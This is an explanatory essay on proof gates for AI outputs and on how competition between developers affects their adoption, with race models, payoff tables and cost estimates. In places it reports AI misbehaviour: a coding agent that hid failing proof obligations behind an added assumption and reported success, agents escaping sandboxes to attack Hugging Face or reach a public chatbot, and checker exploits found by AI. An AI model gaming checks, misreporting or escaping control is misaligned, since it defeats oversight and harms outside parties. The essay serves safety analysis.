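# Race Dynamics and the Cost of Requiring Proofs for AI Outputs

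## What a proof gate is and why adoption decides its value

A proof gate is a rule that an AI system's output, whether software or an action, can be released only with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. A small program called a proof checker must accept the proof. A specification is a statement in a formal language of the property the output must have, for example that a program never reads another user's files or that a payment never exceeds an agreed budget.

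The idea is older than current AI. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described how an operating system could run programs from strangers. The operating system publishes a safety policy, the stranger sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program. For a long time, few people outside research worked this way because specialists had to write the proofs by hand. AI systems now write many of them, and several groups have proposed gates for AI outputs.

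### How a gate works

A person usually writes the specification. An AI system then produces the output, and a prover, which may be the same system, writes a proof. The checker tests whether each step of the proof follows from the rules of the logic. The gate releases the output only if every step does. Otherwise, the prover gets an error message and can try again.

Take a function that moves money between two bank accounts. The sender has balance x, the recipient has balance y, the requested amount is n, and all three are whole numbers. The function returns new balances x′ and y′. The specification reads:

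For all x, y and n: if x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, then x′ ≥ 0, y′ ≥ 0 and x′ + y′ = x + y.

So no account goes below zero, and no money appears or vanishes. Suppose the AI writes code that returns x − n and y + n if n ≤ x, and otherwise leaves both balances alone. When n > x, nothing changes and the claim is trivial. When n ≤ x, the sender's new balance x − n is at least 0, but the prover also has to show that y + n ≥ 0, and it can't, because n might be negative. With x = 10, y = 20 and n = −50, the function leaves the recipient with −30. The AI changes the condition to 0 ≤ n ≤ x, the prover can then show that y + n ≥ 0, and the checker accepts the proof.

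The faulty version would have passed a thousand tests with positive amounts. Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that a safety claim covers every input and every length of run, so no finite list of passed tests can settle it, but a single finite proof can. Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad event. "No balance is below zero" is an invariant of the corrected function. It holds when the accounts open and each transfer preserves it, so it holds after any number of transfers made one after another.

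### What the gate takes on trust

This procedure doesn't depend on the prover's honesty or skill. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical. Kleppmann (2025) concluded in *Prediction* that a language model's fabrications do little harm here, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

The gate must stop the prover from changing the statement it was asked to prove. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites an industrial report of a coding agent that suppressed failing proof obligations by adding an assumption, then reported success. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops the proof language Lean, blocks such tricks. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of AI systems on mathematical conjectures, Comparator holds a trusted copy of the statement and accepts a submission only if it proves the identical statement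 from permitted axioms. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, must also recheck the proof from scratch.

The guarantee still depends on the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for it to hold. Kang and Kim list four conditions. The checker must accept only real proofs, the logic behind it must be consistent, the specification must express what people meant, and the mathematical model must match the system that actually runs. The transfer function can fail on either of the last two. A function that refuses every transfer also meets the specification, though it would be useless to a bank. And the proof treats balances as whole numbers of unlimited size, while many real programs store them in 64 bits, where a large enough sum can wrap round and come out negative. The proof would still be valid for the model, but it wouldn't cover the program that runs.

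Kang and Kim describe a real case of such a mismatch. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They got out through a package registry. The designers had treated it as a channel for fetching software, but the agents could also make it send its own requests. A safety proof about the designers' model of the environment would have been valid, but it would not have prevented the escape.

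The checker has turned out to be less reliable than Kleppmann's claim that it is "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker" suggests. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a July fix for a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept any theorem, even with Comparator in place, and its *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists more repairs in August. One bogus proof had also got past nanoda, an independent version of the kernel. An OpenAI researcher had found another flaw using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent turned it into two working exploits.

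These bugs are probably less worrying than they sound, because people went looking for them and one repair to the kernel protects every gate that uses it. Still, a gate puts the prover under strong pressure to pass, and an AI that can find proofs can evidently also find bugs in a checker. Independent checkers help, but two of them can share a flaw, as in the August case.

A kernel may also leave some steps unchecked. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a hardware project in which Lean's kernel checks the link from specification to design files, but two later links, closer to the circuit, depend on SAT solvers. These are search programs that report whether a logical formula has a solution, and "no solution" here means that two versions of the design never differ. Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers of related kinds, and several reported "no solution"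 when one existed. Philipp's remedy is to accept a solver's answer only with a certificate that a verified checker approves, and to publish a list of whatever people must still trust.

### Code, actions and the physical world

How much of the world a proof must describe depends on what the gate controls. For code, the proof must describe the program and the machine it runs on, and one accepted proof covers every later run. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for small programs that users load into the Linux kernel. Lean proofs show that the checker is sound, so users don't have to take it on trust. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) takes proofs down to the compiled bytes of xv6, a teaching operating system. AI agents helped write the proofs, and the researchers did not have to inspect them because the proof assistant Rocq checks them. The researchers did have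 to steer the agents, with prompts that ran to about three times the length of the paper. The work found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the model of the processor, a part of the trusted base that people seldom examine.

An AI agent that books, pays and sends things needs a gate that checks each action. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) put the agent inside a sandbox called the Airlock, where each tool call must carry its own proof. In their example, a travel agent's AI may commit at most 2,000 euros, fees included, and may send a passport only to the consulate. After it has booked a hotel for 900 euros, the next booking needs a proof that the new total stays within the limit. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger, no valid proof exists, so the call does not run even if the Airlock doesn't detect the attack.

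Each proof has to cover everything the agent cannot see, every reply the tool might give, and anything that may change while the checker runs. In return, the guarantee holds even for a hostile agent, but it depends on accurate tool descriptions. If the hotel charges more than the description allows, spending can exceed the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues proved their guarantees in Lean but did not measure whether agents find the proofs in time or how much useful work they finish. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) makes a related proposal to require certificates only for selected actions.

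The hardest outputs to gate are those that act on the physical world, such as steering commands for a car or instructions for a DNA synthesis machine. A proof about software alone cannot show whether a DNA sequence is dangerous, because that depends on biology.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known framework for these harder cases, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system, or its output, meets the specification relative to the world model, and nothing is released without that guarantee. For DNA synthesis, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease, the specification would reject sequences that could help make pathogens or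 toxins, and the verifier would confirm that the risk from a given sequence stays below a conservative bound.

The framework allows both proofs that harm never occurs and bounds on risk, which are weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Ad hoc testing is level 1. They count the guarantee as strong only from level 8 up, where the developer can calculate how much the search has left uncovered. A proof gate in the strict sense belongs at the top of this scale.

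Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by allowing a world model to include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets the specification over n steps according to the model, then it meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee can be weak. With an error of one in a thousand per step, it is only about 37 per cent over a thousand steps. It is stronger if the system runs for fewer steps between checks. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right. They further argue that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because people may not be able to read an accurate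 model, as Dalrymple and colleagues accept for models of human behaviour.

The claim that matters for competition between developers is that guaranteed systems could plausibly remain "competitive with AI systems without such guarantees". A developer presumably has to repeat thorough testing for each new system, but can reuse specifications and verification methods, so each further system should cost much less to verify. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, goes further in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) and calls the view of verification as a tax on development outdated. Both claims are forecasts, and the argument about reuse leaves out the loss of useful outputs that a gate rejects because nobody could prove them safe.

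Dalrymple's research programme at ARIA, a British public research agency, originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". By November 2025, while keeping the overall vision, ARIA had redirected funding from specialised AI systems to a broader set of verification tools, because frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme's designers expected (ARIA, 2025).

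### Race dynamics and the share behind the gate

Whether a gated system can keep up matters because of race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety effort so as not to fall behind. That pressure depends on the safety tax, which is the extra expense, delay or lost capability of a safer system compared with a less safe rival. If a gate adds two weeks to every release and a rival has no gate, those two weeks are part of the tax. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a burdensome safety measure gives developers an incentive to disregard it, and that solving the technical problem will not be enough unless people implement the solution everywhere.

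Let e be the fraction of harm that a gate prevents in the outputs it covers, and s the share of all expected harm that comes from those outputs. If nothing else changes, the gate removes e × s of total expected harm. A nearly perfect gate (e = 0.99) covering outputs that cause 5 per cent of the harm removes about 5 per cent of the total. A mediocre gate (e = 0.5) covering outputs that cause 60 per cent removes 30 per cent, about six times as much.

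The share s measures expected harm, so the proportion of developers who use a gate can be a misleading estimate of it. Those who adopt one voluntarily are likely to be the cautious ones, whose outputs would have done less damage anyway. The share can also fall after adoption. Suppose a gated developer accounts for 20 per cent of the expected harm, and the gate slows it so much that half its customers take the same work to an ungated rival. Then s drops to 10 per cent and the protection halves, although the gate works as well as before. A gate's value therefore depends on whether developers will use it while their rivals do not, and on how much doing so disadvantages them.

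Defensive software is a partial exception. A bank or power grid that runs verified code gets some protection against all AI agents, including those from developers who never use a proof gate, so the potential victim has to adopt the gate. But this protects only against attacks that the specification rules out, and it doesn't stop an ungated model from helping someone design a pathogen.

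## How competition discourages developers from paying for safety

Economists and AI researchers have modelled races between AI developers since at least 2013, and in most of their models, safety measures slow developers down. A proof gate does this too, because proofs take time to find and the gate blocks outputs that have none. Across the models, rivalry leads developers to cut safety, but the models differ on how much it would help to have a safeguard that slows developers less. That difference matters a great deal for proof gates now that AI systems write many of the proofs.

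### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

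A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

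s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ ≥ en.

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). If µ = 1 and the rivals are bitter (e = 1), it is 50 per cent with two rivals and 80 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues read µ as the importance of capability compared with risk-taking. It can also represent how little safety lowers a team's score. If full safety lowered the score by half a point instead of a whole one, the effect on the race would be the same as doubling µ. So a gate that took half as long would cut the risk from 50 per cent to zero with two teams, and from 80 to 60 per cent with five. Halving the enmity between teams would reduce the risk by the same amount.

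This version is optimistic because it assumes that teams don't know every team's capability. If they do, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is large enough. Two bitter rivals with µ = 1 now face a 67 per cent risk of disaster. If safety slowed teams down only a tenth as much, the risk would fall to about 10 per cent, but it would never reach zero, because some races are close and a leader with a narrow margin reduces safety to stay ahead.

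Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safest when none of them knows anything about capabilities. In 2013 they thought real AI research was close to that state, since nobody knew how hard AI was. Developers now publish benchmark scores with each release, so the version of their model in which capabilities are public probably fits better today.

Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to gates. First, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out in its restatement of the model, and the model leaves out people outside the race. The teams are therefore cutting precautions against a disaster that would ruin them too. Second, the model has one race with one winner. This may suit a decision about whether to gate the systems that do a laboratory's own research, if being first there is decisive. It suits a gate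 on banking software much less well, because a developer who ships two weeks late loses only some sales.

### A race in which unsafe developers move faster

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the speed advantage directly. A race takes W rounds of development. Safe developers pay a cost c in every round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move at a speed s greater than 1 (Armstrong and colleagues used s for safety). The market pays out b in each round, which the developers share according to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize B. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p_r of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned. There is also a chance in each round that an unsafe developer is exposed and earns nothing for that round.

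Developers in this model copy whoever is doing well, with occasional mistakes, rather than working out an optimal strategy. Han and colleagues calculated which of three behaviours becomes common: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the other developer's previous move.

When the race is short, the prize dwarfs everything else and the results follow from a little arithmetic. Two safe developers tie and share the prize, so each averages B/2W per round. Two unsafe developers also tie. They finish s times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p_r, so each averages (1 − p_r)sB/2W. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety when

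p_r > 1 − 1/s.

What they actually do depends on another comparison. A safe developer who races an unsafe one loses and gets almost nothing, while the unsafe one averages (1 − p_r)sB/W. Safety tends to spread only if it pays better than recklessness against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If the risk of a setback lies between these two values, developers would all be better off developing safely, but they drift into developing unsafely. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, also derives the condition for N teams, in which the 3 becomes N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), or about 11.4 for five teams. The table gives the setback risk at which each condition starts to hold.

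| Speed of unsafe developers | Developers as a group gain from safety | Safety spreads, two teams | Safety spreads, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1.1 | above 9% | above 70% | above 92% |
| s = 2 | above 50% | above 83% | above 96% |

Suppose a developer who skips the proof gate works 10 per cent faster. Two developers would both be better off using the gate if skipping it carried more than a 9 per cent risk of a ruinous setback. But they would tend towards using it only if the risk were above 70 per cent, and few safeguards in any industry prevent a risk that large.

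Making the gate faster doesn't help much here. Cutting unsafe developers' speed advantage from 100 per cent to 10 per cent lowers the risk threshold at which safety spreads, but only from 83 per cent to 70 per cent. Even if the advantage shrank almost to nothing, the threshold would fall only to 67 per cent, because an unsafe developer with any lead takes the entire prize. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, by contrast, teams differ in capability by luck, so a slightly slower team is only slightly less likely to win.

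Armstrong and colleagues probably have the more realistic picture, because developers differ in chips, staff and data, and a 1 per cent delay will seldom decide who leads. Han and colleagues' result is still a useful warning about two closely matched developers, since each may fear that any delay will be decisive.

Safety has better prospects in longer races. If the final prize is far off, the income from each round matters more, and conditionally safe developers do well because they lose ground to unsafe ones for only one round. With Han and colleagues' standard values (b = 4 and c = 1) and no outside monitoring, the formula in their earlier version implies that conditional safety does better than recklessness once the setback risk exceeds 25 per cent, however fast the unsafe developers are. Conditional safety only works if developers can see what their rivals did in the previous round.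 A proof supplied with the output would make that fairly easy, because a rival could run the checker itself, whereas it can't easily confirm a promise about internal testing.

Han and colleagues also found conditions in which developers as a group gain from taking risks, and they suggest that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. That advice doesn't apply to gates, because they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. Even in the version where others share the setback, those others are competitors in the same race. A gate that protects the public could therefore be worth having in all of those conditions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the model isn't based on data. It also ignores the possibility that unsafe work slows the whole field by damaging public trust.

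### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more money, chips and staff into speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe (termed "doom" in the model), but the firm then takes longer to reach AGI.

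Their main result is that if several firms share a fixed pool of resources that one firm used to own, a larger part of the pool goes into speed. Suppose a single firm with 100,000 chips would use 30,000 on safety. Five firms with 20,000 chips each would together use fewer than 30,000, because each worries about being overtaken. AGI then arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom. If a proof gate needs computing power and specialists to write specifications, the model implies that each firm would spend a smaller share of its budget on the gate as more rivals entered.

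Firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens above a critical market size. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

As an invented example, suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening if the firm stays out of the race. If the firm joins, the chance rises to 31 per cent, but the firm gets a one in five chance of a prize worth 50, provided there is no catastrophe. Staying out has an expected value of −30 and joining about 7 − 31 = −24, so the firm joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

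When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom also depends on the critical size. The extra resources raise the risk in a market with more firms than that. With fewer firms, they can lower it, because each firm expects a future worth protecting and spends part of the money on protecting it. Restricting chips to slow AI down could therefore make the eventual AGI less safe when there are few firms.

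Models with quite different mathematics give similar results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or postpone. Uncertainty usually makes waiting attractive, but in the model's "suicide region" firms deploy as fast as they can despite expecting to lose money. The size of the catastrophic risk doesn't affect their choice, because they would suffer the catastrophe whether they deployed or waited. By November 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) was describing underinvestment in safety due to competition as a familiar mechanism.

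But pausing can also be a stable outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both can pause until it catches up, and neither gains by continuing to develop while the other pauses, but if they are far above it, they race.

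The same two firms could also race the whole time, and this too can be stable, because racing is each firm's best choice if it expects the other to race. With the simplest kind of disaster risk, this remains true even when safety improves almost as fast as AI can. For gates, this means that better proof tools could make a joint slowdown possible, but the firms would also have to trust each other to slow down. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a joint slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about information, which is understandable because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and have no agreement to police.

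Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a single firm could start a slowdown by convincingly committing to move more carefully. Its rivals would then feel less pressure and should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. Requiring proofs for all its outputs would be such a commitment only if the firm could not quietly drop the requirement when a rival pulled ahead.

### Rivalry and external harm in a two-firm game

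These models mostly cover disasters that would also harm the developers. Much of the harm that a proof gate could prevent would instead fall on people other than the developer who caused it. If AI-written software leaks the medical records of a million patients, the patients bear most of the damage.

This example game uses invented numbers. Two firms, A and B, sell similar AI outputs, and each decides whether to gate. Each gated output gives the firm a private benefit of 3, perhaps through fewer refunds and a better reputation, and spares outsiders harm worth 20. The direct cost of gating is c. If only one firm gates, some customers move to the other firm's faster product, so the gating firm loses a rival penalty r and the other firm gains it.

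Each firm therefore gets 3 − c if both gate and 0 if neither does. A firm that gates alone gets 3 − c − r, while its rival gets r. The tables list A's payoff first.

Start with an expensive proof and a large rival penalty, c = 5 and r = 4.

| | B gates | B does not gate |
|---|---|---|
| A gates | −2, −2 | −6, 4 |
| A does not gate | 4, −6 | 0, 0 |

Neither firm will gate its outputs, because gating one costs the firm 5 and gains it only 3. Rivalry makes gating even less attractive, but a firm with no competitors would face the same loss. Society would gain 3 + 20 − 5 = 18 from each gated output, but the firms ignore the 20 because it goes to other people. An agreement between the firms would not help, since both prefer that neither gates.

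Now let the cost fall to c = 2 while the penalty stays at r = 4.

| | B gates | B does not gate |
|---|---|---|
| A gates | 1, 1 | −3, 4 |
| A does not gate | 4, −3 | 0, 0 |

Both firms would be better off if both gated, since each would earn 1 instead of 0. But A does better by not gating, whatever B does. It earns 4 instead of 1 if B gates, and 0 instead of losing 3 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so neither gates. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Only competition stops the firms from gating, since a firm without competitors would gate every output.

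Finally, take a cheap proof and a small penalty, c = 1 and r = 1.

| | B gates | B does not gate |
|---|---|---|
| A gates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A does not gate | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Gating is now the best choice whatever the rival does. A earns 2 rather than 1 if B gates, and 1 rather than 0 if B doesn't.

A firm gates when c + r is less than its private benefit of 3. The external harm of 20 doesn't affect this decision, and firms would behave the same way if it were 2,000. When c is between 3 and 23, a gate would benefit society, but no firm would choose one even without competitors, because the harm falls on others. When c is below 3 but c + r is above 3, the obstacle is rivalry, and a binding agreement between the firms would be enough. This distinction matters for the choice of legal remedy, because a rule that only guarantees equal treatment of competitors would solve the prisoner's dilemma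 in the second case but force firms to act against their interests in the first.

It also shows that cheap proofs may not be enough. With r = 4, the firms would not gate even if proofs were free. A firm that gated alone would get 3 − 4 = −1, and a firm whose rival gated would earn 4 by defecting but only 3 by gating. The sum of the cost and the penalty has to fall. The penalty depends on how long customers wait, how many useful outputs the gate blocks, and how readily customers switch. Armstrong and colleagues give some reason to expect the penalty to shrink along with the delay. But in the short race that Han and colleagues describe, the penalty stays close to half the value of the prize until the delay disappears, because a safe developer gets half the prize in a tie and almost nothing if its rival is even slightly faster.

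The tables describe a single decision, but firms that compete repeatedly can do better. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose each firm gates until the other defects, then never gates again. A firm that keeps gating earns 1 in every round, while one that defects earns 4 once and nothing afterwards. If each round has a probability δ of being followed by another, continued gating earns an expected total of 1/(1 − δ), which is at least 4 when δ is 75 per cent or more. Two firms that expect to compete for years could therefore keep each other gating without outside help, but not if each thought the next model might decide the race.

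When only one firm gates, society gains less than the figure of 20 suggests, because some customers take their work to the ungated rival.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the clearest public example of a developer weakening a safety promise because of competition. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards it needed before its models reached given levels of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The promise didn't depend on what other developers did.

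Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

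This is how a firm in the prisoner's dilemma reasons, and the policy's appendix fits that reading. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, so that a delay would do little harm to its position. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. The second promise resembles the conditionally safe strategy, but it is weaker because conditionally safe developers start out safe and stop only when a rival is unsafe, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only after its rivals have demonstrated their safety. If every developer adopted the same condition, each could wait for the others to demonstrate safety first.

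The change is good evidence that competition affects what a developer will promise, but much weaker evidence about what a developer will do. Anthropic did not abandon a safeguard it was using, and its policy says the situation the company fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed not only competition but also tests that could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and a political climate hostile to regulation. It also said that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, however much it spent. A report by RAND, a research organisation, had described the highest level of security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) as "currently not possible". A company that simply wanted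 more freedom might have given the same reasons, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's were sincere.

The same announcement contains evidence against a simple race to the bottom. In May 2025 Anthropic, acting alone, switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies later added similar filters. This looks like the game with c = 1 and r = 1, where a safeguard is worth adopting whatever rivals do. A proof gate might spread in the same way if it cost about as much as those filters, but one that added months to each release would be closer to the commitments that Anthropic dropped.

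### OpenAI pauses anyway

Leading developers sometimes stop work even while their competitors carry on, as OpenAI has done twice. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI suspended some uses of its models in its research systems. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, though it didn't estimate what it had lost to competitors.

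The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

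OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not join in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. So a leading developer accepted delays of about two weeks without any assurance that its competitors would slow down too. The race models, read strictly, would not predict this.

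The pauses are easier to explain if the private benefit of safety can change. In the prisoner's dilemma above, c + r is 6 and the private benefit is 3. An attack on another company, with lawmakers watching, might raise that benefit to 8, and the firm would then pay for safety whatever its rival did. Several changes had raised the benefit for OpenAI. Its own agents were getting out of its control, which threatened its systems as well as other people's. It also had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development at that level, so pausing was partly a way to keep its own promise. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that politicians and experts were also pressing AI companies to slow down.

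The pauses show that a developer can delay unilaterally despite competition, but not that it would accept delay before anything had gone wrong, as a proof gate requires. Both pauses were also short, and OpenAI could end each one when it judged the problem was under control. A developer with a proof gate would face the delay again with every new output.

By then, the heads of both companies had called for a general slowdown, according to Condon. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety requirements. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support such rules out of self-interest, because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. The companies' requests fit firms that would rather be safe but would fall behind if they acted alone. They would also fit firms that wanted credit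 for asking and expected to be refused. President Trump did refuse, saying that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

The closest comparison to a proof gate is probably the monitoring that OpenAI introduced alongside its first pause. Automated systems now watch its most capable models during training and testing with tools. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used for the inference (running a model) that it monitors. Like the cost of a gate, this cost recurs for as long as the safeguard is in use. OpenAI said that it would not bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The direct cost is large, but customers of its released models pay no more and wait no longer because of it, which limits OpenAI's disadvantage against rivals. It would be harder to shield customers from the effects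 of a gate on the outputs they receive.

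## What a gate costs per output in delay, computing and capability

In the two-firm game, the computing used for proofs is part of the direct cost c, while waiting times and rejected outputs add to the rival penalty r. Both c and r depend on how long it takes to find and check a proof, and on how often a rejection forces another attempt.

Suppose generating an output takes G seconds, searching for a proof takes S and checking it takes K, and each attempt passes with probability p. If every rejection means starting again, a released output needs 1/p attempts on average and takes

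(G + S + K)/p

seconds, compared with G seconds without a gate. With invented figures of G = 10, S = 30, K = 0.1 and p = 0.5, that comes to about 80 seconds, eight times as long as an ungated output. A checker ten times as fast would save less than a fifth of a second. Halving the search time would save 30 seconds, and so would raising the pass rate to 80 per cent.

The formula is a little pessimistic, because a rejected proof doesn't always mean that the output was bad. The prover may have made a mistake in proving something true, in which case only the proof search has to start again. But the developer often can't tell from a rejection whether the output is bad or only the proof is, and so has to decide how long to keep searching before giving up on the output.

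Developers can shorten the delay by using more computing. If one prover has a 50 per cent chance of finding a proof within a minute, four provers working independently have a 94 per cent chance but use four times the computing. The real gain is probably smaller, since provers built on the same model tend to get stuck in the same places.

### Why checking is cheap and search is not

Checking a proof is mechanical, but the prover has to choose each step. If there are ten plausible moves at each step, a 33-step proof is one of 10³³ possible sequences, yet the checker reads only 33 steps. Good provers skip almost all of the bad sequences, but no program can settle every statement that a logic as rich as Lean's can express. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may fail to find a proof in time even when one exists.

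*Keel*, the verified checker for programs that users load into the Linux kernel, includes a 33-step proof about a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte space. The first record takes u bytes and the second gets the remaining 800 − u, so they always fit. The kernel's built-in analysis tracks the two sizes separately. Because each could be as large as 800, the analysis allows for a total of 1,600 and rejects a safe program. The proof supplies the missing fact that u + (800 − u) = 800. A solver outside the kernel finds the proof, which takes up 852 bytes.

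Keel checks 98.6 per cent of such proofs in 12 to 13 microseconds (millionths of a second). The larger ones take a median of 55 microseconds. Its designers also proved that checking time grows at most in proportion to the size of the input. Without this limit, a hostile prover could stall the gate with a proof that took hours to check.

Keel's proofs concern simple arithmetic on fixed-size numbers. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, studied Lean certificates for language models' outputs and agents' actions. Rechecking a certificate typically took less than 100 milliseconds on a laptop, which Koomullil gives as an order-of-magnitude figure. Starting Lean can take much longer. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) needed 43 to 50 seconds to check files of up to 416 theorems about agents' actions, nearly all of it spent loading Lean and its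 mathematics library. A gate that keeps Lean running should need to load them only once.

Search can also be fast when there are few possibilities. Sankar and colleagues had Lean try up to 32 small corrections when their guard blocked an agent's action because of a wrong detail, such as a refund to the wrong card. Lean found a correction and proved that the rules allowed it in 88 of 252 cases. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds and at most 70, while checking the result took a median of 8.

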